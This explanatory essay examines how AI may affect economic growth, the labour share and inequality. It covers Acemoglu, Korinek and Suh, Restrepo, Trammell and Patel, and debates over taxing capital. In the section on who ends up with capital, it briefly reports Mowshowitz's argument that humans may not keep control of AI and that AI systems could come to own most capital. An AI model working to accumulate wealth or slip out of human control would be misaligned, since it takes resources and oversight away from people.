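Acemoglu expects AI to have a small effect on the economy. He estimates that it will raise GDP over ten years by slightly less than the 1.6% in the modest scenario. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each, and the modest scenario uses the same method. In that scenario, labour accounts for 60% of costs, AI does 4% of human tasks, and the gain on each is 0.30 in logarithms, so productivity rises by about 0.7% (0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30).

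More optimistic economists mostly disagree with the inputs, not the multiplication. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two forecasts from 2023, one from Goldman Sachs, that AI will add 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The Goldman Sachs forecast doesn't cover the labour share, so it doesn't show who would receive the extra income.

The gain per task is especially uncertain. Korinek and colleagues start from 0.30 to 0.45 log points (about 35% to 57%), based on workplace trials and leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Claude is 1.6 log points, which would make people five times as productive. The true average is probably much lower than that, because people choose to use Claude for tasks it does well. But the trials mostly tested older models, so they may understate the current gain.

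Critics also object that adding up savings on existing tasks misses new products and faster scientific progress. Korinek and colleagues include faster research and find that it adds very little by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments. They think this estimate is probably too low, and some of their reviewers agreed.

Many economists' forecasts are closer to Acemoglu's than to the extreme scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, found that economists expected American GDP and productivity to stay close to their historical trends until 2030. They gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14% chance.

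If Acemoglu is right, AI won't move a large part of national income to owners, but it could still reduce workers' pay. So-so automation, which takes over many tasks but saves little on each, has this effect and is consistent with a low estimate of growth.

### Is AI already reducing the American labour share?

American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had also reported a record low of 52.8% for the previous quarter.

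The Commerce Department's broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. This figure is lower partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. Neither figure is comparable with the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model, which is a conventional round number.

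Most of the decline came before generative AI. Moll and colleagues' figures imply a fall of 8.5 points between 1980 and 2014, while Korinek and colleagues cite research that puts the fall over four decades at a little more than 4 points. Economists also disagree about the cause. One explanation is that automation took over workers' tasks and too few new ones replaced them. Others are that companies moved factory work abroad, that unions lost bargaining power, and that very profitable companies with few employees took a larger share of sales. These could all be partly right.

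AI can't have automated enough work to explain much of the decline in labor's share of income. In the simple model, that share falls by about 0.8 percentage points from 60% if AI does 1.4% of human tasks entirely alone and has created no new ones. The true effect is probably smaller, since people still do much of the work they use AI for.

The AI boom could also lower the labour share without automating anything, by raising the profits of chipmakers and other suppliers. In a $32 trillion economy, an extra $100 billion of profit with no extra wages would lower the Commerce Department's measure by about 0.15 percentage points.

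Since late 2019, US productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. Output per hour grew much faster in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest in six years, but one quarter can be a fluke. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) contrasts that quarter's growth with slower growth in pay. Over the past year, productivity rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by 0.7% after inflation. Some of that difference may come from expensive petrol, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts pay for the prices consumers face, not the prices firms charge.

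Anton Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading. It may take longer to tell from the labour share which scenario is unfolding, because it hardly differs between them before 2028. The modest scenario's fall of 0.6 points by 2030 would be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations, but the extreme scenario's fall of almost 15 points, most of it in about two years, would be obvious.

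## What happens to inequality if AI can replace most labour?

If AI could do almost everything people now do for pay, most income would probably go to the owners of the computers and robots. Pay might still rise, because a small share of an enormous economy can be worth more than a large share of today's. Nobody can observe such an economy, so the debate is about which models' assumptions to believe, and the most important assumption is how easily capital can replace labour.

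### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. The same number determines how income divides when an economy builds up capital:

capital income / labour income = constant × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. Suppose owners receive 40% of income and workers 60%, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' is 0.67, and capital per worker then rises eightfold. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is a third and the ratio doubles to 1.33, which gives owners about 57% of income. If σ is 0.7, the exponent is about −0.43 and the ratio falls to 0.27, which gives owners about 21%.

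The table adds what happens to pay, if technology is otherwise unchanged.

| σ | Owners' share | Output | Average pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21% | × 1.9 | × 2.5 | × 1.0 |
| 1 | 40% | × 2.3 | × 2.3 | × 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 57% | × 2.7 | × 2.0 | × 3.9 |

In the first row, owners have eight times as much capital but earn no more from it. In the last row, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 43%, but their pay doubles.

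In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a fall in labour's share of income is more likely to raise wages than lower them. They prove that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives workers the highest pay depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is higher, more automation raises pay.

*A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (Rognlie, 2014) reviews 31 published sources and finds that 26 put σ below 1, with a median of 0.52. But these studies looked at machines that needed workers. Giving a worker a second hammer adds little to output, whereas a robot that can hammer on its own adds output without another worker. If AI removes the need for workers, σ could rise well above anything in the historical data.

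### Piketty's forecast, and why most economists rejected it

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, reckless heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. Rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns, so they own a growing share of the capital. Slower economic growth also increases capital relative to income. In Piketty's framework, a country that saves 12% of its income and grows by 3% a year ends up with capital worth four years' income (12 divided by 3). If growth halves to 1.5%, capital ends up worth eight years' income.

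More capital raises owners' share of income only if σ is above 1. Piketty thought it was, but he measured income after subtracting depreciation, the value that capital loses as it wears out or becomes outdated. Most estimates of σ ignore depreciation, and Rognlie shows that this makes a large difference. Suppose a machine earns 10% of its price each year and loses 5% to depreciation, leaving its owner with 5%. If extra machines push earnings down by a tenth, to 9%, the owner's net income falls by a fifth, to 4%.

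A net σ of 1.5 therefore requires an ordinary σ of about 2.3, higher than at least 30 of the 31 estimates. Rognlie also found that housing accounts for the whole long-term rise in capital's net share in Piketty's data. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) again traces the rise mostly to housing, and concludes that building up more capital would probably lower owners' share.

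### The argument that AI will prove Piketty right

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) accept most of this criticism but argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty, though wrong about the past, is probably right about the future.

They add their own historical evidence. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that the economy was short of it. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equally good robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Growth in the richest countries has also been steady for centuries, whereas it should have sped up if machines could multiply without workers.

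Trammell and Patel's first premise about the future is that machines will stop needing workers. People might still have jobs, but customers would regard a machine-made alternative as a fairly close substitute for anything a person produced. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100. Expectations have probably shifted since 2023, and researchers now likely expect this sooner.

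If AI replaced most labour, income would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. If capital earned all income and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the American income Gini would be around 0.75, the figure Trammell and Patel use for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The American figure would probably be higher than 0.75, because much of what poorer families own is housing, which does not help make robots. Trammell and Patel put the Gini for shares at well over 0.9.

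The next premise is that the rich will keep getting richer relative to everyone else. Suppose two families live entirely on capital that earns 10% a year. One has $10 million and reinvests nine-tenths of its returns, and the other has $100,000 and reinvests half. After 50 years they have about $744 million and $1.15 million. The poorer family is more than eleven times as rich as before, but the richer family now has nearly 650 times as much as the poorer one, up from 100 times. In the past, the richer family's saving would have raised wages and lowered returns, but it wouldn't if AI could do the work, because labour would no longer be scarce.

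Rich investors may also earn higher returns, because they can buy into private companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell sounded less worried about this on Patel's podcast in June 2026, and guessed that investing in the whole market would keep getting easier.

Finally, the fortunes have to last. Heirs have often squandered them, but trusts can stop heirs from doing so, and very long lives would mean fewer heirs. A family that did lose its capital could never earn it back by working. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

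Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

### Would pay fall?

All of this concerns shares of income, but Trammell and Patel say that pay might still be very high in absolute terms. People have argued about how machines affect workers' absolute pay since the Industrial Revolution. The economist David Ricardo first expected machines to benefit everyone, but by 1821, as Paul Krugman recounts, he thought workers' fear of them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

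*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends the task model from the previous section and finds that wages collapse once AI can do any task a person can, which is what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means here. The paper describes a race between automation, which takes work away from people, and the building of capital, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

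The table is a hypothetical example based on the simplest version of their model. One unit of capital does as much as one worker on any task that machines can do, and tasks are hard to substitute for each other (they use an elasticity of 0.5). There are six units of capital per worker to start with, and 60 in the rows marked "ten times the capital". A worker with no machines produces $20,000 a year.

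| | Output per worker | Average pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | $20,000 | $20,000 | 100% |
| Machines can do two-thirds of tasks | $108,000 | $64,800 | 60% |
| Machines can do 90% of tasks | $140,000 | $20,000 | 14% |
| Same, with ten times the capital | $851,000 | $362,000 | 43% |
| Machines can do all tasks, with ten times the capital | $1,220,000 | $20,000 | 2% |

Pay collapses in the third row even though people can still do some tasks that machines can't, because there are too many workers for those tasks and some have to compete with machines. Once there is enough capital, the last tenth of the work, which only people can do, becomes the bottleneck and pay rises sharply. Pay collapses again, permanently, when machines can do that work too.

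Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. If automation continues at its historical pace and some tasks always remain, pay rises forever. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times as fast but pay collapses. In the fourth, a burst of automation lowers pay until enough capital has accumulated for it to recover.

Pascual Restrepo, who helped develop the task model, sounds more optimistic. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, concludes that workers as a group earn more in a world with AGI than before it, even as their share of income falls to zero. In his model, output eventually becomes:

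output = A × (computing power + human work measured in computing power)

A worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her, with each unit valued at what one extra unit would produce. Her pay stays above zero because computing power always has other uses, but her pay stops growing with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does up to 10^18 operations a second, so all living people together do roughly 10^28. The world's computers could one day do 10^54 operations a second.

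His proof that workers don't lose as a group is that they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so they must earn at least that much in the wider economy to be willing to join it.

The two models conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI world with one that has no computing power, where workers produce everything by themselves. That is like comparing the last row of the table with the first, and pay is $20,000 in both. The collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is the fall from the second-to-last row to the last. Workers today earn far more than they could without machines, so a very large pay cut would still be consistent with Restrepo's guarantee.

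Whether the pay cut happens depends on whether computing power is scarce. If it is, Restrepo finds that firms give a task to AI only when wages have risen to what the AI costs, so total pay climbs smoothly to its final level. If computing power is plentiful but firms still have to work out how to automate each task, pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that needs it. Computing power seems scarce at the moment. In June, Patel said that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since.

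Restrepo's guarantee also fails if workers need something else that is scarce. Workers in a zone without AI would need farmland, and data centres and solar farms could outbid them for it. Korinek and Suh find that limited supplies of resources such as minerals can eventually bring stagnation as well as a collapse in wages. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help people find more land and energy.

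Less capable AI could be worse for workers in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation helps workers only if it vastly outperforms them, so the danger is a long period of automation that replaces workers without doing their jobs much better. Trammell considers such a period possible but unlikely, because technology good enough to replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast.

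### Would people still pay for human work?

The most direct objection to Trammell and Patel's first premise is that machines can't replace all labour, because customers sometimes want a person. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls this kind of work the relational sector. It includes musicians and athletes, but also parts of other jobs. Even if AI does all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, patients may still pay extra for a human to explain the result and comfort them.

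On Patel's podcast, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they heard there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot and bids for the AI-made one didn't change. People seem to pay for a connection with the artist, which is hard to mass-produce.

Even a weak taste for human work could keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell illustrates this with an imaginary consumer:

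satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, a consumer has K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services. The goods can give her up to ten units of satisfaction, and the services up to one. But as K grows, each extra machine-made good soon adds almost no satisfaction, so their price falls sharply. If L stays at 1, the share of her spending that goes to human services rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

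Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that everyone would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people bought cars and phones instead. Human services also take time to enjoy, and as machine-made entertainment improves, fewer people may want to spend an evening on anything else.

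The American evidence so far supports him. Research by Joachim Hubmer, which Trammell cites, finds that richer people spend more of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. The labour share has fallen anyway, because new technology keeps creating uses for capital.

Imas suggests looking at what billionaires buy today to see what everyone might buy later. One response to his essay is that this confuses getting richer with getting new kinds of products, since even a billionaire can't buy what nobody has invented yet.

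Restrepo goes further than Trammell and assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good AI, but not to one that knows everything about her and is available all night. Imas admits that economists lack the data to settle this, because for most jobs nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved. If Imas is right, the labour share could stay high indefinitely. But if most of the money went to a few star performers, typical workers' share would still collapse.

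### Do returns fall as capital grows?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital owners' share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100%. People stop adding machines when the next one would earn too little to cover its depreciation and reward them for saving. Fast progress makes depreciation harder to cover, because this year's chips lose value when next year's come out. Albrecht thinks a loss of 30% a year is plausible for AI hardware.

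The earlier example with σ at 1.5 shows how much this matters. Suppose that when owners' share is 40%, machines earn 40% of their price a year. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a further 3% return, people stop adding machines when earnings fall to 33%, and owners' share rises only to 44%. If machines lose 5% a year instead, people keep adding them until earnings fall to 8%, and owners' share reaches 89%. The share approaches 100% only if depreciation and the return savers want add up to less than 6.4%, because machines' earnings never fall below that level in this example.

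This is a good objection to the claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero, but a weak one to the claim that it will fall a long way. If capital's share reached 89%, almost all income would still depend on who owned capital. Better AI could also raise the return on investing in machines, which would keep people building them.

Albrecht also regards perfect substitution between capital and labour as an extreme case. But in both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's, perfect substitution follows from the premise that AI can do every essential task. Anyone who rejects this result has to argue that AI won't be able to do all of these tasks, or that people won't accept its work.

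The economist Garett Jones objects, more playfully, that capital could become so abundant that it is free, like air, so its owners would earn nothing (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that if machines cost nothing and can do everything workers can, workers would earn nothing either. Jones's argument is a thought experiment, and savers would presumably stop building machines long before the machines became worthless.

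### Who would end up with the capital?

Owners might spend their fortunes or give them away. Imas points out that past tycoons built libraries, and that most people eventually want admiration more than they want more wealth. If owners had all the machine-made goods they wanted and spent the rest of their money on human company, performances and care, labour's share of income would rise.

Trammell answers that even if only a few people never tire of accumulating wealth, they will save the most and, after enough time, own nearly everything. Generosity by everyone else would only delay this. Some philanthropy wouldn't even delay it, since a foundation that invests its money and spends slowly is one more owner of capital. Giving shares to people who have none would reduce inequality for as long as they kept them.

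Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion obviously follows from their premises, but he disputes their unstated assumptions that humans will still own the capital, that humans will still control the AI, and that governments will enforce property rights over fortunes of any size. He argues that if AI systems can own property, the best investors will be AI systems, and they will end up with the capital. A Gini coefficient calculated only for humans would then leave out most of the inequality.

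### Could governments tax capital?

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage them to work. Redistribution might also take only a small share of the economy's output. If output were five times today's and capital owners received 90% of it, a 10% tax on their income would raise 45% of today's GDP.

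Taxing capital is difficult because owners can move it to countries with lower taxes. Robot factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, and high returns would let investors shift their capital quickly by reinvesting those returns elsewhere, without moving existing machines. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all the returns in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will have twice as much as the other in around a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes a year at most. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to tax capital together, but a country that refused could grow so fast that the others would be unable to punish it.

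Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, a 50% tax means a machine has to earn 10% before tax. People would then build fewer machines, so workers would have less to work with and earn less. He notes that Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on capital growing easily, and that this also makes capital hard to tax.

His objection is strongest while workers still need machines, as they do now and would for much of any transition. In the fourth row of the table above, pay is so high because capital is abundant. The objection is much weaker after full automation, when pay is $20,000 whether there are six units of capital per worker or 60. A tax on capital would then slow growth and so lower future tax revenue, but it would barely affect wages. Taxing capital too early could therefore hurt workers more than taxing it late, provided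 they still had enough political power to tax it later.

Governments could also tax other things. Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tom Holden prefers a tax on consumption, which doesn't discourage saving. Trammell and Patel agree that it could equalise what people spend, but a flat consumption tax would leave capital, and the power it brings, with the same few people. They also suggest taxing large inheritances, since people seem to care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend. A tax on land and other natural resources wouldn't drive anything abroad, but only about 5% of income goes to the owners of these resources.

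Governments could also give people capital, such as shares, instead of cash. Imas worries that people who live on a monthly payment would depend on whoever was in power, whereas shares would be their own property. Choosing the shares is difficult because today's leading AI companies may not be the ones that make the money. Trammell suggests buying shares with money from a broad tax rather than seizing part of whichever company is well known.

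Trammell thinks poor countries, which can't tax American or Chinese capital, should give priority to buying a share of the world's companies now, though he wouldn't give up on training workers. A fund worth $1,000 per person would grow to about $38,000 in 20 years if AI pushed returns up to 20% a year, and to about $2,700 if returns were 5%. But in Burundi, $1,000 is more than five years of GDP per head.
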